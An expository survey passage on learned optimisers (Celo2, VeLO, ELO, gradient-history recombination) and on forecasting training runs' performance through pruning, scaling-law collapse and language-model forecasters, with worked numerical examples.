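Most designs apply the same tiny network to every weight separately. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe one that several later systems build on. It reads 39 numbers for each weight. These include the weight's value, its gradient, three running averages of past gradients (over roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps), a running average of squared gradients, and similar averages for the weight's row and column in its matrix. Others encode how many steps have passed. The network outputs a direction d and a magnitude m, and the new weight is

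θ_new = θ − λ₁ · d · e^(λ₂m),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are small constants. The network has only 197 weights of its own, and the same 197 can train a model of any size. One of the 39 inputs is essentially Adam's own update, so the network could come close to copying Adam by passing that number through.

### Meta-training through simulated runs

Meta-training uses the optimiser in many simulated training runs. An inner loop trains a small model with the current version of the optimiser. An outer loop then changes the optimiser's weights to lower the inner model's final loss or its average loss over the run.

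The simplest learned optimiser has one adjustable number, the learning rate. For the loss (w − 0.18)² from the first section, three steps from w = 0.10 reduce the loss to 0.0003 with a learning rate of 0.20, 0.0001 with 0.25 and 0.00003 with 0.30. An outer loop starting at 0.25 would therefore raise the rate.

The outer loop can calculate this slope by tracing the effect of every update on all the later ones. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) showed why this fails in long runs in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*. In the example, the slope grows exponentially with the length of the run. A learning rate of 1.05 multiplies the distance from 0.18 by −1.1 at each step, and a rate of 1.06 multiplies it by −1.12. The second rate gives 1.4 times the loss of the first after 10 steps, but 37 times the loss after 100.

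A small change to the optimiser can also make a long run end in a different minimum. Metz and colleagues used momentum to train a single weight on a loss curve with two valleys. With low momentum, the weight settled in the first valley. With slightly more, it reached the deeper second valley, and with more still, it swung between the two before settling in one. In longer runs, the final loss changed almost in jumps as momentum increased, which leaves the outer loop without a useful gradient.

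Judging the optimiser on short stretches of training avoids this but favours quick reductions in loss over long-term progress. Wu, Ren and Liao (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found that meta-optimisation over 100 steps chose learning rates several orders of magnitude too small. A low rate quickly reduces the fluctuations from batch noise, so the loss falls at once. It also slows progress along the flatter directions of the loss surface, but this effect becomes visible only much later.

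Evolution strategies avoid exploding gradients by making random changes to the optimiser's weights, training a model with each version, and moving the weights towards the versions that gave a lower loss. Averaging over many versions smooths out jumps in the loss, but each update requires several complete training runs. A variant called persistent evolution strategies (PES) needs less computation per update because it updates the optimiser after each short segment of a run, then continues the same run. It keeps a running total of the random changes so that later updates account for the delayed effects of earlier changes.

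PES removes the short-horizon bias but gives noisier gradient estimates. *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023) cut runs of 5,000 steps into segments of 10. Ordinary evolution strategies failed because of bias, and PES did poorly because of noise.

### How this differs from weight prediction

NiNo learned from 1,000 completed Adam runs. A learned optimiser's own updates determine which weights it receives next, so it can't rely on a fixed collection, and each new version needs new simulated runs. But meta-training scores the optimiser by the loss it achieves, not by how close it gets to recorded weights, so it can learn to reach better results than any recorded run.

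A learned optimiser computes every weight update, whereas NiNo predicts future weights only once every 1,000 steps. This difference may be why NiNo transferred better in Knyazev and colleagues' comparison.

### VeLO

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to solve these problems with scale. They meta-trained their optimiser on randomly generated tasks that included image classifiers, language models, autoencoders and even other learned optimisers. They used evolution strategies on complete training runs, most of them short but some as long as 200,000 steps. This took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU-month is one of Google's AI chips running for a month). Moudgil and colleagues say this is roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

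For each weight matrix, VeLO uses a recurrent network that takes summary statistics, the training loss and the fraction of the run completed. This network generates the weights of a tiny network that updates the individual entries, so VeLO is also a hypernetwork. Without a programmed learning-rate schedule, VeLO learned to start with small steps, increase them, and shrink them again towards the end of the run.

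In the first tests, VeLO beat Adam on all 83 small tasks, even though Metz and colleagues had tried 15 learning rates per task for Adam. VeLO was more than four times as fast as Adam on about half of the tasks. It also beat a relative of Adam, which had 1,000 tuning trials per task, on over 85% of the tasks.

VeLO lost its advantage on large models, falling behind tuned baselines above about 500 million weights (600 million according to Moudgil and colleagues). In the largest test, on a language model with 8 billion weights, VeLO was unstable and did worse than Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. Metz and colleagues had not tuned Adafactor, and it used a quarter as much data per step as VeLO. VeLO also performed worse in runs longer than 200,000 steps.

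An independent test was less favourable to VeLO, even on moderate-sized tasks. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five ordinary optimisers at their default settings. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on one of the four tasks. On ImageNet its training loss was more than twice Adam's, although its validation loss was the lowest. The user also has to tell VeLO how long the run will be. On two of the tasks, changing that number by a quarter determined whether VeLO reached the target training loss, so it still needed tuning, which its developers had hoped to avoid.

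VeLO's update also takes longer to compute than Adam's. In *PyLO*, Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2025) rewrote VeLO to run efficiently on GPUs and timed it on a GPT-2-style model with 355 million weights. Computing the gradients took 590 milliseconds per step. Adam's update added 20 milliseconds to this, while VeLO's added 284, so a whole step took 43% longer with VeLO. These timings used batches of only four texts. The update takes the same time whatever the batch size, so with 32 texts per batch, a step would take about 6% longer with VeLO.

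In a full run on this model, VeLO reached a loss of 2.89, compared with 2.91 for tuned Adam. Janson and colleagues also tried μLO, a learned optimiser that needs less compute and was meta-trained on runs of 1,000 steps. On ImageNet, it diverged after 65,000 steps.

### Celo2

Celo2, from February 2026, gives up part of VeLO's ambition. It learns only the direction of each update and leaves the learning rate and its schedule to the user. For each weight matrix, one step works as follows:

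1. A network with two hidden layers of eight neurons computes one number per weight.
2. The method that Muon uses adjusts the resulting matrix so that no single direction dominates.
3. The program divides the matrix by its root mean square, the square root of its average squared entry.
4. It multiplies the result by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights, along with a little weight decay.

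The third step divides each matrix of updates by its root mean square, so that the overall size is always the same. A matrix with two entries, 3 and 4, has a root mean square of 3.54, so the entries become 0.85 and 1.13. Entries of 300 and 400 would give the same result. If the user chooses a suitable learning rate, an optimiser trained only on tiny networks therefore cannot take steps of the wrong size in a large one. In a version without the second step, normalisation lowered the loss of a 30-million-weight language model from 3.96 to 3.81.

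Meta-training used PES on four tasks, in which small networks classify digits, clothing, house numbers and photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The runs lasted 100 to 2,000 steps. Moudgil and colleagues also multiplied each network's starting weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000, so the optimiser had to handle very different scales. Without this rescaling, the loss on the same language model was 4.42 instead of 3.81. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours in total, while VeLO's took about 650,000 times as many chip-hours.

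On the largest model tested, a GPT-3-style language model with 1.3 billion weights, Celo2 finished with a lower validation loss than AdamW and VeLO. On an ImageNet transformer trained for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as any meta-training run, Celo2 reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half the steps.

The AdamW baseline may have been too weak, though. Its learning rate came from earlier studies with larger searches, and Moudgil and colleagues tuned the weight decay further. But the rate fell by a factor of 24, from 0.0048 for the 124-million-weight model to 0.0002 for the 1.3-billion-weight one, while Celo2's best rate fell by a factor of ten. AdamW also used a decay of 0.999 for its average of squared gradients. Moudgil and colleagues chose 0.95 for Celo2 because 0.999 raised its loss by 0.08 on the 30-million-weight language model. AdamW might also have done better with 0.95.

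Celo2 learned its weights from images alone, but its developers used a language model to select its size and several other settings.

Most of Celo2's lead over AdamW on the 124-million-weight model may come from a hand-designed method. One variant of Celo2 differs from Muon only in using the network's output, instead of a running average of gradients, as the matrix that goes into the second step. This variant finished with a loss of 3.3559 and Muon with 3.3564, after Moudgil and colleagues had tried ten learning rates for Muon. The variant was ahead for most of the run, but the final difference is negligible. The standard version of Celo2 finished slightly behind Muon, at 3.3679.

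Celo2 increases the running time per training step by a factor of about 1.3, which Moudgil and colleagues attribute to the second step. It therefore saves time only if it reaches the target in less than 77% of the baseline's training steps. It also needs more memory, storing about five numbers per weight, including the weight itself, compared with three for Adam.

### ELO

ELO (efficient long-horizon learning), first released in July 2026, changes how an optimiser learns but can keep Celo2's design. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) point out that meta-training usually starts every run from random weights. The optimiser soon learns to handle the early steps, but most of the compute still goes to repeating them.

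ELO instead saves a checkpoint from shortly before a run went badly. To find that point, it keeps a score that rises and falls with the loss but never goes below zero. If the loss goes 2.0, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 1.7, the score is 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, so it peaks at the fourth value. ELO saves the weights and the optimiser's state from 50 steps before the peak, and 80% of later runs resume from such a checkpoint. Because a resumed run can produce the next checkpoint, training can continue far beyond 2,000 steps.

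An untrained optimiser would soon ruin such long runs, so ELO first trains it to imitate an expert optimiser. At the start, the expert makes all the updates, and the learned optimiser is scored on how closely it matches their direction and size. The expert's share of the updates then shrinks to zero, and the ordinary training loss gradually replaces the imitation score. Muon was the best expert for Celo2's design.

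Meta-training used the same kind of tiny image tasks as Celo2 and took about six and a half hours on one H100 GPU. ELO does not change Celo2's update rule, so each step should take the same amount of compute.

Huang and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each optimiser and chose the weight decay on a 124-million-weight language model. ELO's version of Celo2 beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon reached the lowest validation loss in the largest test, on a model with 1.3 billion weights. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their learned optimisers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones.

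The gains on images depend on the baseline too. In the first version of the paper, ELO raised Celo2's ImageNet accuracy with a ResNet-50 from 74.0% to 76.3%. In a revised version, which averages three runs, ordinary Celo2 and AdamW both reached 75.8%, and ELO reached 76.1%. ELO's gain over AdamW was larger with a vision transformer, from 74.0% to 76.4%. Huang and colleagues did not report Muon's results on these image tasks.

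Muon may have had room to improve. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) found that matching the length of Muon's gradient average to the length of the run substantially improved it in the longest runs. Celo2 has three averages of different lengths, so a fair comparison would tune the length of Muon's single average. It would also help to measure the cosine between Celo2's updates and Muon's during a language-model run, because a value near 1 would mean that meta-training had mostly rediscovered Muon.

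### Recombining past gradients

In October 2026, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, proposed an optimiser that chooses how much to rely on gradients of different ages. It stores the latest gradient, the average of the two before it, the average of the four before those, and so on. Six averages cover 63 steps. The weights are divided into groups of up to 256, and for each group a network with 37,389 weights predicts one share per average, plus an overall scale s:

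update = −s · (a₁S₁ + a₂S₂ + … + a₆S₆)

The shares a₁ to a₆ are never negative and add up to 1. For example, if there were only three averages, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a scale of 0.5, the weight would change by −0.12. Every update is a mixture of past gradients, so the network has much less freedom to make a bad update than Celo2's network does.

Meta-training took 0.87 hours on one Nvidia B200 GPU. It used four tasks, three classifying images and one classifying artificial data, with networks of 2,142 to 8,450 weights. Each run lasted 160 steps, and the outer loop traced the effects of updates over only 20 steps at a time. The optimiser still worked in runs of 250,000 steps on small language models, although such a short window should cause short-horizon bias. Perhaps the restricted form of the update limits this bias.

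The optimiser's headline gains are measured against Adam at its default learning rate, with no schedule. Choi and colleagues also tuned Adam and three other optimisers for each task, and the table gives the best result from these four.

| Test | Learned optimiser | Default Adam | Best tuned optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny, loss | 3.46 | 3.78 | 3.64 |
| GPT-Tiny, loss | 4.28 | 4.29 | 4.25 |
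| Vision transformer on CIFAR-100, accuracy | 31.2% | 25.4% | 33.5% |
| Nine graph networks, average accuracy | 76.4% | 73.8% | 76.2% |

In the two language tests, Adam updated the embeddings and the output layer, and the learned optimiser updated the rest. When the learned optimiser updated everything, its loss on BERT-Tiny rose to 3.76, higher than tuned Adam's. The tuned baselines also didn't use learning-rate decay, which usually improves results.

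In the largest test, on BERT-Base with 109.5 million weights, the learned optimiser and default Adam both ended at a loss of 7.41. BERT-Tiny, with 4.4 million weights, reached less than half that loss, so both BERT-Base runs had evidently failed to learn much, and the tie is little evidence of how well either optimiser works.

Storing six averages takes three times as much memory as Adam's two, and covering a run of 250,000 steps in full requires 18 averages. On BERT-Tiny, the optimiser finished faster and with a lower loss than VeLO and Celo2. Choi and colleagues did not compare it with Muon.

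They also tested Celo2 with its developers' recommended settings, without tuning its learning rate. It had a loss of 5.16 on BERT-Tiny and an accuracy of 15.9% on the vision transformer, both far worse than default Adam's.

### Shared structure without a forecast

Celo2's learned rule has a few hundred adjustable numbers, fitted on tiny image classifiers, yet it can train a language model with 1.3 billion weights. The relation between recent gradients and a good next step must therefore be similar in very different networks. Adam and Muon were earlier evidence of this, since each is a short formula that works on almost any network. Learned optimisers show that an automatic search can find such a rule in a few GPU-hours, but they have not yet shown that it finds much that people had missed.

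This common structure concerns how to respond to a gradient. It doesn't determine where training will lead, because later gradients depend on the data. Finding the weights 1,000 steps ahead with a learned optimiser requires computing 1,000 more gradients.

Computing those gradients also limits how much time a learned optimiser can save. Janson and colleagues found that it took up 97% of the time for each step with Adam, so a learned optimiser can halve training time only by more than halving the number of steps. On a network with 1.3 billion weights, ELO's version of Celo2 would have needed more steps than Muon to reach the same loss.

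## Forecasting a run's performance instead of its weights

Many decisions about a training run depend only on how well the network will perform. Someone comparing 100 settings can forecast each run's final accuracy and stop all but the run with the highest forecast. The forecast doesn't produce a trained network, so the chosen run still has to finish training.

### One loss curve, two sets of weights

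Permutation symmetry is one reason that performance is easier to forecast than weights, but two runs can share a loss curve even without reordered neurons. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w and then by a, and the correct output equals the input. For an input of 1, the loss is (aw − 1)². Two runs use a learning rate of 0.2, one starting with both weights at 0.5 and the other with both at −0.5.

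| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in both runs | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Each weight, first run | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Each weight, second run | −0.50 | −0.65 | −0.80 | −0.92 |

The two runs have the same loss at every step, but their weights move in opposite directions. If a forecaster can't distinguish the runs, averaging their losses still gives the correct loss, but averaging their weights gives all zeros, which has a loss of 1.

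Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, found a similar gap between loss and weights in GPT-2 models with 124 million weights. Their paired runs were identical for the first 199 of 9,536 steps, then differed in one of the 256 texts in the next batch. Speck and Shepard detected no difference in final held-out loss, but the final weights were up to 44% as far apart as those of runs with different random seeds. Any forecast from the first 199 steps would be the same for both runs, so it would miss at least one run's final weights by at least half the distance between the two.

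*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a single weight early in training can lead two otherwise identical runs to different solutions, although this sensitivity fades quickly. Performance varies much less between runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares ten random seeds at each of five language-model sizes and reports that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

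### Dropping weak runs early

Stopping the runs with the lowest current accuracy saves compute in a large comparison, but it can discard slow starters that would have overtaken the leaders. In one set of 192 ResNet-18 runs, each lasting 100 epochs, the rank correlation between current and final accuracy fell from 0.81 at epoch 10 to 0.55 at epoch 50.

The method in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, from November 2026, ranks runs by their forecast accuracy instead. The researchers used nine collections of recorded image-classification runs. For each collection, they trained predictors on some of the complete runs and tested them on others. The predictors used up to three kinds of information:

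- **Performance:** current and recent accuracy and loss.
- **Weight statistics:** the mean, variance, range and percentiles of the weights, for the whole network and sometimes for each layer.
- **SANE codes:** the output of an autoencoder that cuts the weights into pieces and describes each piece with 128 numbers.

A typical predictor used these measurements from the four latest checkpoints, along with how they changed from one checkpoint to the next. It forecast test accuracy either five epochs ahead or at the end of training.

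Every five epochs, the program ranks the remaining runs by their forecasts, keeps a fixed share and permanently stops the rest. If it keeps half, 100 runs become 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. The runs had already finished, so the researchers could check what each stopped run would have achieved. The table shows the gap in final accuracy, in percentage points, between the best run in the original group and the best run left after pruning. The last four rows use boosted decision trees.

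| Ranking by | Six collections of convolutional networks | Three collections of ResNet-18s and vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 0.51 | 6.43 |
| Forecast from accuracy history (LCNet) | 0.56 | 2.47 |
| Forecast from accuracy and loss history | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Forecast from performance and SANE codes | 0.55 | 1.85 |
| Forecast from weight statistics | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Forecast from performance and weight statistics | 0.54 | 0.17 |

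All these forecasts are for the end of training. Forecasting five epochs ahead helped much less. In the three harder collections, it reduced the loss from 6.3 points to 4.8 at best, and that reduction could be due to chance.

Accuracy and loss alone account for most of the improvement, and weight statistics add another 0.34 points. That small gain may come from differences in network width in the three harder collections rather than from information in the weights about future training. The predictor may be using weight statistics to infer width, which anyone running the comparison already knows. Giving the predictor the width directly would test this.

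On the Tiny ImageNet ResNet-18s, one SANE-based predictor saved 45% to 79% of the epochs needed to train every run in full, except when it kept 90% of the runs at each round. Ranking by current accuracy saves almost the same amount, because the schedule determines how many runs continue. Forecasting therefore selects a better run for about the same compute. These savings exclude the compute spent on the complete runs needed to train the predictor, so the method is best suited to repeated searches over similar networks.

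### Does the past add anything to the present?

In principle, the next training update depends only on the current weights, the optimiser's stored averages, the learning rate and the next batch. Past checkpoints can therefore help a predictor only by supplying information about the current state that its other inputs leave out.

In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, Hofmann and Mäder (October 2026) tested how much this helps in practice. They trained small networks on 12 tasks in a row, then on a thirteenth that was the same for all of them. One training regime cycled through three tasks, another used a new task each time, and a third alternated between tasks very similar to the thirteenth and tasks almost opposite to it. At each of four checkpoints, they trained a copy of the network on a new task for 100 updates and tried to predict how much its loss would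 fall on average over those updates.

The baseline was a linear model that took 748 measurements of the current checkpoint as input. These included its losses, weight sizes, gradients, momentum, outputs on fixed inputs, and the effect of one trial update. Two history models used the same measurements plus a record of earlier training. One compressed this record into at most four numbers, while the other was a larger recurrent network.

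Hofmann and Mäder had required the compact model to reduce the error by at least 10%. Its error was 21% higher than the baseline's, and the larger model's was 24% higher. Overfitting probably explains much of this, since the models had only 24 training histories to learn from. Using a simpler summary of the history gave an error only 0.9% higher than the baseline's.

The test used only six histories, and Hofmann and Mäder estimate that reliably detecting a 10% improvement would take about 200 or more. History could therefore still provide a smaller benefit.

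History did help with a more distant target. In a second experiment, the task was to forecast the final error of 1,560 runs in which small networks learned mathematical functions. After 12 of up to 240 epochs, the compact history model's forecast error was 13% lower than that of a model using only the latest measurements. It was also 30% lower than when the current validation error served as the forecast, but that baseline is easy to beat so early in training. By epoch 48, the compact model's advantage over that baseline had disappeared.

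Even the early benefit depended on how unfamiliar the task was. It appeared on families of functions absent from the forecaster's training data, but when the training data included every family, the compact history model did slightly worse at epoch 12 than a forecast from the latest measurements alone.

These results matter for Introspection, the Weight Nowcaster Network and NiNo, which all take several past checkpoints as input but no gradients. The difference between two checkpoints shows which way a weight has been moving, but the current gradient and Adam's running averages contain much of the same information. A predictor using only the latest checkpoint, the gradient and these averages would be a good test of whether the earlier checkpoints are useful.

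History could still be the more practical input. Reading saved checkpoints requires no new gradients, and the weight change over 200 steps averages out much of the batch noise in a single gradient. But history added little to LFD-2's long-range forecasts for a convolutional network.

### From scaling laws to whole loss curves

The strongest known compression of training describes only the loss. A scaling law is a short formula, fitted to small models, that predicts the final loss of larger ones. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, quote one that Microsoft fitted for a family of language models:

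loss = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C / 10²²)^(−0.177)

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. With 10²² operations the loss is 1.12, and with 100 times as many it is 0.89. More compute cannot bring it below 0.696, called the irreducible loss.

A scaling law normally gives only the end of a run. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that the whole curve can be predictable too. They trained Transformers with 10 to 80 million weights on chess games and on generated images, giving larger models more data in the proportion that uses compute most efficiently. They then rescaled each loss curve:

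ℓ(x) = ( L(x) − L₀ ) / ( L(1) − L₀ )

where x is the fraction of the run completed and L₀ is the irreducible loss. Suppose L₀ is 2. A small model has a loss of 3.5 halfway through and 3.0 at the end, so its rescaled halfway value is 1.5 / 1.0 = 1.5. A larger model goes from 2.75 to 2.5, which gives 0.75 / 0.5, also 1.5. The rescaled curves of all the model sizes nearly coincided in this way, which Qiu and colleagues call collapse.

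Their explanation starts from a common description of the loss at a constant learning rate:

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

where t is the amount of data seen, p is the number of weights, and μ and ν are constants. When the amount of data is right for each model size, the two power terms at the end of training always have the same ratio, r to 1. The model size then cancels out of the rescaled curve:

ℓ(x) = ( r·x^(−μ) + 1 ) / ( r + 1 )

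For example, with r = 1 and μ = 0.5, every model has a halfway value of 1.21. If larger models get too much data, the ratio changes with size and the curves separate.

When the learning rate decayed to zero, the rescaled curves of different model sizes agreed even more closely. For much of training, the differences between them were smaller than the variation in loss between random seeds at a single model size. This is possible because each curve is divided by its own final value, which removes some of the variation between seeds: a run with slightly lower loss than other seeds late in training usually ends with slightly lower loss too.

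*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to language models with up to 3.9 billion weights. This required the models to have the same learning-rate schedule, the same amount of data per weight, and weight decay set so that AdamW averaged its updates over the same fraction of the run. A numerical fault in the paper's 1.8-billion-weight model became visible in its own loss curve only after 90% of training, but comparing that curve with a 500-million-weight model's showed that the problem had started at about 60%.

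Changing the learning-rate schedule changes the shape of the loss curve, but the new shape is also predictable. The formula in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) can predict the curves for new schedules from at most three training runs.

Bu and colleagues combined collapse with a scaling law to predict the loss of MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion weights. They used Microsoft's scaling law, the curves of much smaller models and three checkpoints from the first 23% of the large run. On the remaining 92 checkpoints, the average error was 0.34%. Most of the loss is irreducible, so this percentage makes the forecast look more accurate than it is. By Microsoft's law, the final loss should be about 0.80, of which only 0.11 is reducible, and the error is roughly 2.5% of that 0.11. They also made the forecast after the run had finished,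 using a law from Microsoft's own report. If Microsoft fitted that law partly to MAI-Base-2, the test was easier than it appears.

Bu and colleagues found that the length of the weight vector also followed a common curve in their own language models. But the length doesn't determine the vector's direction.

### Forecasts that use the training plan

In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models to forecast 682 recorded training runs from the first 20% of each curve, the settings, a description and the training code. On pretraining losses, the best model's error was 70% lower than that of a forecast of no change, compared with 66% lower for the best method that only fits curves. On noisy reinforcement-learning curves, mostly of rewards, the reductions were 43% and 13%. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

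Forecasts also saved compute compared with keeping the runs that had the best current scores. In ten sets of pretraining runs, Zhao and colleagues continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first after 20% of training. On average, the chosen runs' final losses came close to the best. Matching that result by keeping the current leaders required continuing a quarter to half of the runs, so the forecasts reduced training compute by 34% in one group of sets and 43% in the other. In fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts did no better than keeping the current leaders.

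One test used 72 new runs of a language model with 124 million weights. In half of them, the code froze the model's word embeddings partway through training, after the part of the curve that the forecasters saw. Given a description of this change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each picked the better run in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead at the time of the forecast was right only 46% of the time.
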